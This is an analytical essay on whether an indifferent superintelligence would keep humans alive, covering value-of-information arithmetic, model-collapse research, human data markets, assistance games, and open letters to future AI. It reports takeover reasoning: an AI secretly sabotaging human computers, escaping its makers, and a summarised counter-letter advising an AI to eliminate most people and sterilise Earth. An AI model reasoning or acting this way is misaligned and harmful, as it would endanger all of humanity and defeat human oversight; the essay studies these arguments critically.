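value of information = E_s[ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a).

The first term is the average result when the agent observes and then takes the best action for what it has seen. The second is the result of the best action it can choose without observing.

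Suppose the maximiser knows that it will meet one of two kinds of rival, an aggressive one with 90% probability or a patient one with 10%. It can prepare for only one of them. If it prepares for the right one it keeps everything it has, and if it prepares for the wrong one it keeps half. Without further information it should prepare for the aggressive rival, and can expect to keep

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

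of its resources. If it could find out which rival was coming, it would always prepare correctly and keep all of them. Finding out is therefore worth 0.05. A weak clue would be worth nothing, though. If something in human history raised the probability of a patient rival from 10% to 40%, the maximiser would still prepare for the aggressive one, so the clue would not have improved its decision.

Suppose the chance of ever meeting a rival is only 1%, and let q be the chance that watching living people reveals which kind of rival it is when nothing else would. The value of watching is then 0.01 × q × 0.05, or q/2,000. Leaving Earth in sunlight would take about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. Watching is worth that much if q is about one in a million.

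These numbers are invented, but they show that the essay's "however small the chance" is not silly. Still, q includes only what the AI could not learn in any other way. It is hard to say what living humans in particular would reveal about a war between superintelligences, so one in a million might be much too low or much too high.

The same arithmetic can also justify interfering with people. The essay makes an exception for cases in which humans threaten the AI's survival, and the most obvious threat is their building a second superintelligence. Suppose watching people is worth 5 × 10^-10, enough to justify leaving them their sunlight. If leaving them alone also created more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a rival that took half of everything, the risk would outweigh the benefit. The AI could prevent this by secretly sabotaging their computers, but then it would no longer be leaving them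 alone.

### How many people it would need to watch

Most of what an AI could learn about people in general, it could learn from a small number of them. Suppose it wants to know the average of some human trait. The expected squared error of its estimate is

σ²/n,

where σ² is how much the trait varies between people and n is the number of people it has observed at random. After a thousand people, the error is a thousandth of what it was after one. Observing the other eight billion could remove only that last thousandth.

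Observing rare events requires more people, and *AI Needs Us?* is right that such events can matter a lot. If one person in a million does something the AI hasn't seen before, a sample of a thousand would probably miss it. A sample of about three million, less than 0.05% of humanity, would give the AI a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A smaller population could also supply more examples over time. Watching eight million people for a thousand years would give the AI as many person-years of observation as watching everyone for one year.

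Finzi and colleagues' measure gives a stronger reason to keep a large population. They estimate that when computing power is plentiful, the structure an AI can extract from D units of data grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where β is the exponent of about 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. A thousandth of the data would therefore contain about 0.7% of the structure. If people wrote equal amounts and this relationship continued to hold, an AI that kept eight million people would lose most of the patterns it could have found in the writing of eight billion. But patterns that an AI can find only by reading everything eight billion people have written would probably not help it fight the screwdriver maximiser.

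Some patterns appear only at the scale of a civilisation. Studying a thousand people, for example, would not show an AI how a world economy collapses. For questions like that, humanity is a single example, so the AI would learn most by finding or creating a second civilisation.

### Designed novelty and spoiled data

One reader of the preservation essay asked how likely it was that a free and happy human society would be the best source of surprises a superintelligence could devise. The reader suggested that the superintelligence might do better by forcing people to be creative, like slaves in a salt mine, by breeding a more obedient species that was just as complex, or by doing without life altogether and building a well-designed chaotic machine.

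The author replied that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on text written by other language models can gradually degrade it. The author added that people care more about the patterns of nature than those of a computer game, which suggested that real complexity is more valuable for learning.

The reply works quite well against the salt mine. Slaves would be poor evidence of how free people behave, so an AI studying free people would have to leave some of them free. The reply works less well against the other two suggestions. An engineered species or a chaotic machine would be physical and capable of real surprises, not a simulation, so the essay's distinction doesn't exclude either one. And if the data must be untouched, the best data may already be in storage. The author noted that text from GPT-4 would influence GPT-5. By that standard, books and web pages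 from before chatbots are purer than anything people write now, and an AI could keep those without keeping anyone alive.

The author also sees signs that people come to value untouched complexity as they grow more powerful. Environmentalism is strong, some islanders in the Indian Ocean have legal protection from outsiders, and space agencies sterilise probes before sending them to Mars. The Mars example is the best of these, because one reason for sterilising the probes is that bacteria from Earth could ruin the search for Martian life, and the essay attributes the same motive to an AI. Concern for the islanders has more to do with their safety and their wishes, which a paperclip maximiser would not care about. The author suggests looking for a preference for complexity in current AI models, which would be better evidence than any of these comparisons.

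A reader of *AI Needs Us?* made a very general version of the substitution objection, arguing that rocks and people are both relics that nobody designed to be interesting, so an AI could make something better for nearly any purpose. The reader excepted only purposes that refer to humanity or to the past.

### Checking simulations against the original

Another reader in the same discussion suggested that an AI might simulate many civilisations to predict what other superintelligences, and the species that built them, would be like. It would need some real humans to calibrate the simulations. Once the simulations were accurate enough, it would no longer need the humans. After collecting its results, it could turn off the simulations too.

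The author doubted that the AI could calibrate its simulations, because humanity is too complex to simulate perfectly. The reader answered that even if simulation worked, the AI would need real humans to verify it. This is a better argument for keeping people, because it doesn't require simulation to be impossible. But because human societies are chaotic, a mismatch in the details wouldn't show that a simulation was wrong, so the AI would have to compare broad patterns, such as how often states go to war or how quickly inventions spread. For many of these, it could use a modest population or the historical record.

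*AI Needs Us?* also raises a moral objection to simulations, which Banks called the Simming Problem in another of his books, *The Hydrogen Sonata*. To get useful answers about a society, a modeller may have to simulate its members in such detail that they think and suffer, and switching off the program would then be mass murder. Bostrom calls such wrongs "mind crime". The objection would not stop a paperclip maximiser from switching the program off. It could stop an AI that minded killing simulated people, but such an AI would presumably also mind killing real ones, so humans would already be safe.

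The reader who raised calibration also pointed out that a simulation could be physical. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man grows up inside a giant television studio without knowing it. A superintelligence could similarly put real people on thousands of planets, each with a sky that was fake beyond a certain distance. This would support a far larger human population than today's. The AI could also start each planet differently, with a plague on one and a famine on another, and compare the results.

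## Humans as training data and as the authority on human preferences

The preservation essay supports the worry about spoiled data with the finding that language models get worse when they learn from other language models' writing. AI developers need information from people today, and they pay heavily for some of it. This is firmer evidence than the billiard-ball example, but it shows what companies need to build a product, which may not be what a superintelligence would need.

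### When models learn from models

Researchers call this decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it mainly to sampling. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions beekeeping, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none mentions beekeeping. If that happens, the successor never learns that beekeeping exists, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Rare things disappear first, and the output gradually narrows to the most common things. Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds other kinds of error.

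Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it on a set of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a score of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely words. The researchers then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model wrote a 64-token continuation of each. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, which the researchers used to train the next model. They repeated the process for each later model.

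The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times. When they kept none of the original articles, the models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous but probably means a rise of that size. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance declined only slightly.

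### Adding instead of replacing

In most of the early experiments, each generation's output replaced the data before it, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases using *TinyStories*, a collection of very simple children's stories. Their largest model began with a prediction error of 1.71. By the fourth generation, the error rose to 2.23 when each new set of stories replaced the last, but fell to 1.59 when the researchers kept all the stories.

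Part of that improvement could have come from more data. To check, they gave a smaller model a growing dataset made up entirely of its predecessor's output. Its error still rose from 1.82 to 2.18, compared with 2.39 when the dataset stayed the same size.

They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If c is the first model's error, then after n generations the error is

c × n when new data replaces old, and

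c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when it accumulates.

After 100 generations, the first is 100c. The second never exceeds about 1.64c, because each generation's mistakes make up a shrinking share of the whole.

Even with accumulation, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse, and they seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. In the language experiment, the "real" data was *TinyStories*, a set of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. A fixed archive of good text kept the later models from collapsing, and nobody had to write anything new.

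### What later studies added

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. *Position* (2025), a critical review, counted eight definitions, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the result for accumulated data, because error can stay below a ceiling even when extra data no longer reduces it.

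*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies networks of models that learn from one another, finds instead that a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the text comes from a stable source. On that account, the danger arises when models learn from one another in a loop with no stable source. Either way, the practical advice for developers is to keep real human data in the training mix, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the standard remedy.

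Synthetic text helps in moderation. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages brought no such gain, and training only on textbooks that a model had invented gave notably worse results.

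Developers now use models to rewrite human text as training data on a very large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic training data, most of it rephrased from the web. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that turning web pages into tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers made them better training material than carefully selected originals. People still supplied most of the content in this machine-written text.

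### How much human text is left

The usual estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024). They put the stock of public human text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for models learning from the same text more than once, and expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the estimate, gives a wide 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

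The larger of the two Trinity training mixtures, which included synthetic text, contained 20 trillion tokens, about 7% of the central estimate. The leading companies mostly keep their totals secret, so outsiders can't say how much text is left. Some languages will run short of text sooner. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

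Running out of new human text would not stop training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could be trained on the same text up to four times with almost no loss of performance, although further repetition soon became much less useful. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that synthetic text can even improve a small model's predictions of the human text it started from.

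### The market for experts

Companies also pay people to write difficult questions, mark a model's answers and demonstrate professional work. One of the best-known suppliers of these workers is Mercor, whose contractors include doctors, lawyers and programmers. In February 2026 it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned up to $100 an hour, according to the Ukrainian report *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (Мінфін, 2026).

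Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and by June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build AI models. Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $400 million in six months. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, so the whole market is larger.

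Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the demand will keep growing because more capable models need more specialised human knowledge. Foody (2026) makes this argument in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which also announces a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion. He has an obvious interest in investors believing it. He has also written that people will teach an AI agent a task once so that it can do it a million times. If so, the demand will last only as long as there are new lessons to teach.

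Mercor is also preparing for training that relies less on human ratings. In July 2026 it announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software where models can learn by completing tasks.

### Training without human answers

Language models can learn without human answers, much as AlphaZero did, in subjects where a machine can check the results, such as mathematics and programming. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further and had the model set its own problems. In the simplest version, the training works like this:

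1. The model writes a short computer program and chooses an input for it.
2. An ordinary computer runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash or give different results each time.
3. The model then gets the program and the input, without the output, and makes several attempts to work out the output by reasoning.
4. The computer compares each attempt with the recorded output, and correct attempts earn a reward.
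5. The model also earns a reward for setting a good problem. If it solved the problem in a share s of its attempts, this reward is 1 − s, except that a problem it never solved earns nothing.
6. Training makes whatever earned a reward more likely, and the cycle starts again.

The model earns a reward of 0.875 for setting a problem that is solved once in eight attempts, and zero for one that is always or never solved. The problems therefore get harder as the model improves. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, yet Zhao and colleagues reported better overall results in coding and mathematics than similar models had achieved with tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

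Their model had already learned to read and program from human text, so the method reduced the need for people without removing it. The method also depends on the computer that runs the programs. When a model has to judge its own writing, improvement usually stops within a few rounds because the judgements are unreliable, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Much valuable work, including most essays and legal advice, has no automatic checker.

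Even teaching a model general knowledge may require much less human text than developers now use. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text. Other models produced this text from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, turning about 80 million tokens into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model trained on it beat models of the same design trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents by 11 to 17 percentage points. But it did less well on tests of broad web knowledge, and the models that wrote the text had learned from far more than 58,698 articles.

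### Text, judgement and wishes

People currently supply AI developers with text, expert judgement and statements of what they want. An AI can store the text, and it can replace expert judgement where something independent of that judgement shows who was right. If a machine and a doctor reach different diagnoses, the disease the patient has determines which is correct, so the machine could turn out to be the better judge. Experts also judge things that depend on people's wishes, such as whether a letter to a dying patient is kind, and these judgements can't be checked in the same way.

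Suppose an AI aims to do what a woman called Maria wants. It might predict her choices better than her husband could, and in time better than she could. But its predictions are correct only if they match what she wants, so no amount of intelligence would make the AI a rival authority on her preferences. It could build a second Maria who was easier to please, but pleasing her would not achieve its aim of doing what the first Maria wants.

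Maria can still be wrong about what she wants. She might ask for a house by the sea and then hate the damp. Her statements are evidence of her preferences, not proof, and a brain scan or a record of her past choices could provide more evidence. But all of this evidence is still about Maria. She may also not have made up her mind until somebody asks, in which case the AI could not have found the answer in a record.

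### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed building AI around this dependence. In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which is how well things go by the human's standards. The human knows those standards, while the machine starts with probabilities for what they might be and updates them based on what the human says and does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, in 2016.

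Suppose a machine is about to dig up a woman's garden. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants vegetables and a 30% chance that she wants a lawn. The right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −10. If the machine goes ahead and plants vegetables, the expected result is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

If it asks first, it will make the right choice and get 10, minus 1 for interrupting her, which leaves 9. Asking is therefore worth 5 more than guessing, which is another example of the value of information, this time with a person as the source.

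A paperclip maximiser could be just as uncertain about what she wants but have no reason to ask, because the garden yields the same number of paperclips whether she prefers vegetables or a lawn. Her answer could be useful indirectly, for instance if it helped the AI predict whether she would get in the way, but then the AI would be treating her as an obstacle rather than an authority.

The value of asking also falls as the machine learns. With these numbers, it should stop asking once it is more than 95% sure of the answer. A superintelligence would need to be much surer than that, because it would be making much bigger decisions. If the difference between right and wrong were 20 million instead of 20, a one-in-a-million doubt would still make it worth giving up 1 to ask. An AI redesigning a continent for its inhabitants would have good reason to keep consulting them, even if it knew them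 extremely well.

This role also needs more people than the others do. A thousand volunteers could show an AI how human preferences vary, but not what a particular person outside the group wants, so an AI that wanted to satisfy everyone would have to learn about everyone. It would already have a reason to keep people alive, apart from needing this information, because most people want to live. Being the authority on their own preferences gives people a say in what such an AI does, but it does not give an AI that isn't trying to satisfy them a reason to keep them.

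### Objections to assistance games

The garden example assumes one owner, who knows what she wants and tells the truth. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, considers a machine that serves several people at once. If it tries to maximise their total satisfaction, each of them can gain by exaggerating. Someone who mildly prefers a lawn has a reason to claim that she strongly objects to vegetables. The paper examines whether the machine could discourage this by having people demonstrate their preferences, so that they lose something by pretending. Results from voting theory suggest that no method will work perfectly in every case.

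*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. Assistance games assume that a person's wishes amount to a utility function, a consistent score for every outcome, which the machine has to estimate. But some values may not be comparable, as Isaiah Berlin argued. A man torn between caring for his mother and joining a resistance movement might have no scores that rank the two. A machine trying to work out which utility function he has may never consider that he has none. This objection is more of a problem for the mathematics than for the idea of asking people. If anything, a man with no settled ranking is harder to replace with a prediction, because there is nothing to predict until he chooses.

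The approach also has practical difficulties. Most early experiments involved at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* increased this to about 10^400, but in an artificial environment. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable AI has the aim assumed in the game, rather than a drive for mere signs of approval.

### Why the AI might not share its developer's need

Companies need human data because they want systems that people will pay to use, and this goal also determines what they count as failure. Shumailov and colleagues measured model collapse by how well a model predicted Wikipedia articles. That is a sensible measure for a chatbot, but a paperclip maximiser would not make fewer paperclips if it got worse at predicting encyclopedia articles. Forgetting how steel behaves would be a problem, but the maximiser could relearn this by using a furnace and some instruments,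 which would be as stable a source as any human author.

An AI's need for human text also comes mostly at the beginning. Once it had learned from the text, it would keep what it had learned, and it could use the same text again to train a successor. At about four bytes per token, the 300 trillion tokens estimated by Villalobos and colleagues would take up roughly 1.2 petabytes and fit on about forty large hard drives.

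Those drives would not contain skills that people have never written down, or anything that people have yet to say. The unwritten skills could matter to an AI that had not yet learned to do everything for itself. What people say in the future would matter to an AI that had to persuade them, bargain with them or predict what they would do, because old records would gradually become less reliable. If the AI was indifferent to people, this new information would matter only while they were still around.

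## Humans kept as a precaution

An AI that had learned everything it currently needed from people could still be wrong about what it would need later. It might keep them as a precaution, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Several writers have made this case in open letters to a future AI. Turchin posted a letter with about 40 arguments in 2017 and was still revising it in 2021. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller et al., 2023) gives a shorter version. Chakrabarti (2025) revised that letter to plead for other life on Earth too.

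A superintelligence would already have thought of anything in the letters, so Turchin writes mainly for what he calls a Young AI, which is more capable than people but not yet superintelligent. He thinks this kind would be the most dangerous, because people could still switch it off and rivals might overtake it. He also worries that it would read books on AI risk, which describe in some detail how an AI could deceive its owners and escape. He gives his letter about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. One reader of the 2023 letter thought it would be too late to argue with a finished superintelligence, but saw a small chance that such letters would influence an AI trained on them.

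James Miller, an economist at Smith College, is more hopeful about the underlying idea. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), he puts humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40%, though he doesn't derive this range from a calculation. He thinks the best hope is that even an AI with no concern for people would see some practical benefit in keeping them.

### A use that appears later

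Option value is the worth of keeping something that may prove useful later. The 2023 letter points out that an AI planning to turn planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now. Some of what it learns might change its mind about humans, and killing them would be hard to undo. Turchin adds that the AI should put off anything irreversible until it has finished improving itself and explored the universe.

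An author on the same forum soon published a counter-letter, written as advice to the AI on getting rid of most of humanity. One of its complaints is that Miller and his co-authors suggest recreating people could cost more than preserving them, but give no mathematics. The comparison is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that a use for humans appears later, and V what that use would be worth. Let c be the cost of keeping humans, s the cost of storing what the AI would need to recreate them, and R the cost of recreating them. If the use would be worth more than R, keeping living people is the best choice only when

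c < pV and c < s + pR.

The first condition means that the AI expects to gain more from keeping people than it gives up. The second means that keeping them takes fewer resources than storing a record of them and recreating them if they turn out to be useful.

Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that people will have a use worth a thousandth of everything it could achieve. Then pV is 10^-9. Leaving Earth in sunlight would take about 4.5 × 10^-10, roughly half as much, so keeping people meets the first condition.

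They have more trouble with the second. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humanity, so s is close to zero. Suppose that recreating everyone would take a millionth of the AI's resources, over 2,000 times what it would give up by leaving Earth in sunlight. The AI would probably never have to do it. If the chance is one in a million, the expected use of resources, pR, is 10^-12. Keeping people would then take about 450 times as much of the AI's resources as storing them.

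In general, if storage takes almost no resources, an AI should prefer to keep people only if recreating them would take more than 1/p times the resources of keeping them, where p is the chance that they will be needed later. If p is one in a million, recreating them would have to take over a million times the resources. The letters are meant for an AI that thinks a later use is unlikely but possible, and the less likely that use is, the stronger the case for storing an archive instead of keeping people.

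An archive might not be enough for every use. Stored genomes could produce human bodies but not anyone's memories or language. Detailed brain scans might preserve those, though nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain in enough detail. Neither would contain the history that humans would have lived through after the archive was made, and a simulation might get that history wrong. If the AI later needed an unbroken human history, it could not recover one with any amount of resources. But p then has to be the chance of that particular need, which is smaller than the chance of any use at all.

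A small population would meet most such needs. The counter-letter notes that conserving three-toed sloths does not require a billion of them and suggests keeping a few thousand humans in a space habitat. The bodies of 8,000 people use about 2 × 10^-21 of the Sun's output. Even if growing their food took a thousand times as much energy, the total would be trivial. If this colony could meet nine in ten of the possible later needs, keeping everyone else would be a precaution against only the remaining tenth. In the example, that precaution is worth 10^-10, which is less than the sunlight they would take up.

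Turchin's figures support this. He allows ten tonnes of space station per person, so housing all of humanity would take about 100 billion tonnes, or one 60-billionth of Earth's mass. A small group would need a few thousand tonnes. Preserving the whole planet would take by far the most resources, but he recommends it because Earth may be unique and its gravity makes it awkward to mine. He also asks an AI determined to kill people to freeze or scan their brains first. Miller and his co-authors similarly ask it to make sure it can bring people back. These are reasonable last requests, but an AI that followed them could keep its options open without keeping anyone alive.

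The need might not last long either. One reader answered the 2023 letter writing as an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. It would probably keep people in some form while it was unsure about them, but it expected to work out the best strategy soon and told them not to count on its uncertainty. This is less convincing for questions that thinking alone can't settle. Even a superintelligence would have to wait tens of thousands of years for a probe to reach the other side of the galaxy before it could find out what lives there, though it could keep an archive for that long.

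### Showing others that it can be trusted

An AI that spreads through space might meet others it can't overpower, and they would have to decide whether to trust it. According to the letters, its treatment of humans would be evidence of whether they should. Turchin compares this to judging a man's character by how he treats pets, children and employees. An AI that killed its makers as soon as it could would be a worrying partner for anyone who might later be weaker than it.

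The same reasoning could apply between AIs on Earth. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller suggests that taking humanity's property would set a dangerous precedent, because any of the AIs might later be in humanity's position. The 2023 letter extends this to copies that an AI sends to other stars. Messages from home would take years to reach the copies, so their goals might drift, and the original AI would be safer if the copies had learned not to destroy their creator.

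An archive of brain scans is a poor substitute for living humans here, because the AI would still have killed everyone. It might not be able to hide the killing, since Earth has been leaking radio signals for about a century. Miller and his co-authors suggest that aliens who had picked up those signals might recognise that the humans they later met were recent copies.

But keeping people would be such a small sacrifice that it would be only weak evidence of an AI's good character. Suppose, for illustration, that 99.9% of trustworthy AIs would spare their makers, and so would 90% of untrustworthy ones, in order to make a good impression. Learning that an AI had spared its makers would raise the odds that it was trustworthy by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.1. Learning that it had killed them would lower the odds by a factor of 0.1/0.001, or 100. An AI that expected to meet others might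 well keep people to avoid creating such strong evidence that it was untrustworthy.

However, if AIs could read one another's code, they would have better evidence and wouldn't need to know how other AIs had treated humans. Miller fears that they could form binding alliances that left people out. He suggests that if developers can't make AIs that people can interpret, they may have to make AIs that other AIs can't interpret either. A reader doubted that developers who failed at the first task would manage the second.

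It is also unclear what the strangers would approve of. According to the counter-letter, most of them are likely to be machines, including some that escaped from their own makers and might sympathize with an AI that had done the same. Chakrabarti keeps the argument from trust but admits in a note that human norms developed among short-lived, similar creatures who lived close together. He thinks those norms would need significant changes before they applied to AIs.

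Miller also considers aliens who are already nearby and would step in. He calls his estimate pessimistic. It allows a 10% chance that such aliens exist, a 50% chance that they would stop an AI from exterminating people, and a 50% chance that they could do so without wiping people out themselves:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.

That gives humanity a 2.5% chance of survival by this route alone, whether or not the AI believes in aliens. Miller's 10% rests partly on the idea that some objects seen by the US Navy might be extraterrestrial. Turchin also discusses UFOs but puts the chance that aliens are here below 1%, which would reduce the result to under 0.25%.

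### What humans reveal about aliens

An AI expecting to meet aliens would also want to know what they would probably be like. Chakrabarti recommends humans as a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution. Turchin thinks an AI would need to simulate human history many times to estimate how civilisations usually end and what kinds of AI they build. The results might help it solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens when there are so many stars. Killing humans early would make such simulations harder.

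Readers had argued about this in 2012, in reply to Sotala's request for examples of "They Will Need Us". One of them claimed that even an AI whose only goal was gold atoms would study its origins for clues about aliens. He thought it might do so for billions of years, because aliens could threaten its existence and it would be hard to learn everything that humans could reveal about them.

The other readers thought the AI would have better things to study. If AIs tend to replace the species that build them, most aliens worth worrying about will be AIs, and the AI could learn about those by studying itself. It could also create new forms of life and experiment on them, whereas human history happened only once. One reader thought a single generation of living people would provide more than enough data. Another accepted that the AI would have this motive but expected it to devote only a tiny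 share of its resources to such study, since each further simulation would teach it less. The defender conceded that human history would matter less once the AI had met some advanced aliens.

Turchin suggests that an AI could also trade what it knew about people, or sell the people themselves to a more benevolent AI. This resembles a scenario in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the owners of an alien zoo buy a copy of an AI's record of Earth. A seller can copy a record as often as it likes, so it needs no living people, and it has no reason to ask what the buyers intend to do. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider the zoo scenario a happy possibility.

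### A test the AI cannot rule out

The letters are also meant to make the AI doubt that its world is real. They rely on an argument Nick Bostrom published in 2003. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of their own past, most minds that seem to be living through that past are in simulations. The creation of the first superintelligence would be an obvious event to simulate. An AI that seemed able to kill everyone should therefore consider that somebody might be testing whether it would.

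Rolf Nelson had turned this into a strategy in 2007. He promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the hostile AIs that people might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI could then never be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones.

Turchin gives at least a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that the simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is mainly about how it treats its makers. Multiplied together, these come to 0.5%. If failing the test means being switched off, he argues, the AI should be willing to use up to 0.5% of its resources to pass. Treating people well would take less than a millionth of its resources, at least 5,000 times less than that limit.

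Donald Hobson, who read an early draft, pointed out that this may not move a paperclip maximiser at all. Let q be the chance that it is in a simulation. If it is, nothing it does will produce a real paperclip. If it isn't, keeping people costs it c. Sparing them therefore changes its expected number of real paperclips by

−(1 − q) × c,

which is negative unless it is certain that it is in a simulation. Such an AI should act as though its world is real, even if it is 99% sure that it isn't.

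Turchin's best answer is that developers will probably test an AI in a simulation before they release it. Only an AI that passed could have a copy of itself released into the real world, where it could make real paperclips. This gives even Hobson's AI a reason to behave well, but only while it thinks its release is undecided. Turchin replies that the simulators could mislead the AI about its age and power, so an AI that seemed to rule a galaxy might still be being tested, although the simulation would have to be extremely convincing.

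The 2023 letter describes another way to reward an AI with real paperclips. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly divides into branches. People in a branch where AI went well could work out which AIs would have spared humanity in other branches, then make what those AIs wanted in their own branch. Cooperation between parties who can predict each other but have no contact is called acausal trade. The plan works only if the branches exist, people can accurately predict an alien mind, and they keep a promise that the AI could never check. Chakrabarti includes the plan but cites an essay by Nate Soares as a reason for doubt.

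Miller's *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* considers a less comforting case, in which it is almost impossible to build an AI that shares human values and most civilisations end with something like a paperclip maximiser. Those AIs might simulate the early history of other AIs to learn what rivals they could meet in space. They would want to see what a new AI did, but would have no reason to reward it for being kind. How much an AI should fear a test of its kindness therefore depends on how often other civilisations have built kind AIs, which nobody knows.

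### Equally small chances on the other side

Most of these arguments resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The usual reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing. An AI could likewise imagine aliens who would attack it for keeping humans, or simulators who would switch it off for wasting resources. The counter-letter suggests that the simulation might be testing whether humans try to enslave an AI.

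Turchin responds to this objection that some of his probabilities are, he thinks, not tiny, and that the many small ones add up. His main answer is that killing people is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can always kill them later. The simulation argument is also asymmetric, because anyone who builds an AI is much more likely to check that it won't kill its makers than that it will.

The answer about irreversibility is weaker than it looks, because archives would make killing people partly reversible, at least from the AI's point of view, and sparing them might also have permanent consequences. People who are left alone could build a second superintelligence, and the first might never get back what it lost to this rival. The counter-letter relies heavily on this danger, and recommends keeping the few thousand survivors where the AI controls the life support, then sterilising Earth.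 Turchin replies that an AI could protect itself by becoming indestructible instead, since no human weapon could destroy machines spread throughout the ocean. This would not protect it from a rival superintelligence.

Adding up many small chances also works only if the list is fair. On the page where Turchin posted his first version, a reader noted that somebody who badly wants to survive will look for reasons to spare humanity, not reasons to destroy it, and concluded that Turchin's arguments were weak evidence at best. Turchin answered that a strong motive can help someone find good arguments, and that it makes some offers more believable. If he promises an AI ten paperclips for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep the promise. The reader was not persuaded, because a desperate person might also lie.

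In his letter, Turchin tries to stop others from manipulating an AI with similar messages by claiming that at least one of several remarkable statements is true. These include that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that all future "simulation prophets" are phony. Whoever made the boldest claim of this kind could manipulate an AI that gave weight to all of them. An AI would therefore have good reason to ignore such claims, and it might dismiss the more modest arguments along with them.

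### Survival without a good life

A reader of the 2023 letter described a disturbing feeling that it exchanged the risk of extinction for the risk of enormous suffering. He doubted that any of the arguments would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living, although he wasn't confident that the letter would change either risk.

His worry fits some of the arguments better than others. An AI that keeps people for a use it hasn't thought of yet needs them intact, but it doesn't need them to be free, happy or even conscious. One that studies them for clues about aliens might want to rerun their wars. The argument from trust is the most favourable to people, because an observer who cared whether they were alive would probably also care how they lived. Turchin makes this point about trade, arguing that a paperclip maximiser would gain nothing from torturing people and would ruin their value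 to aliens. This rules out pointless cruelty, but not a small, dull enclosure. The counter-letter describes such an enclosure, whose inhabitants are expected to be unhappy only "for a few generations".

Miller has a related doubt about AIs that resemble people. A paperclip maximiser has no interest in torture, but an AI with more human motives might. He is unsure which of two AIs is preferable. The first has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of helping people prosper. The second has a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of making people suffer. The second looks much better unless the suffering would be extreme or very long, and a superintelligence could prolong it.

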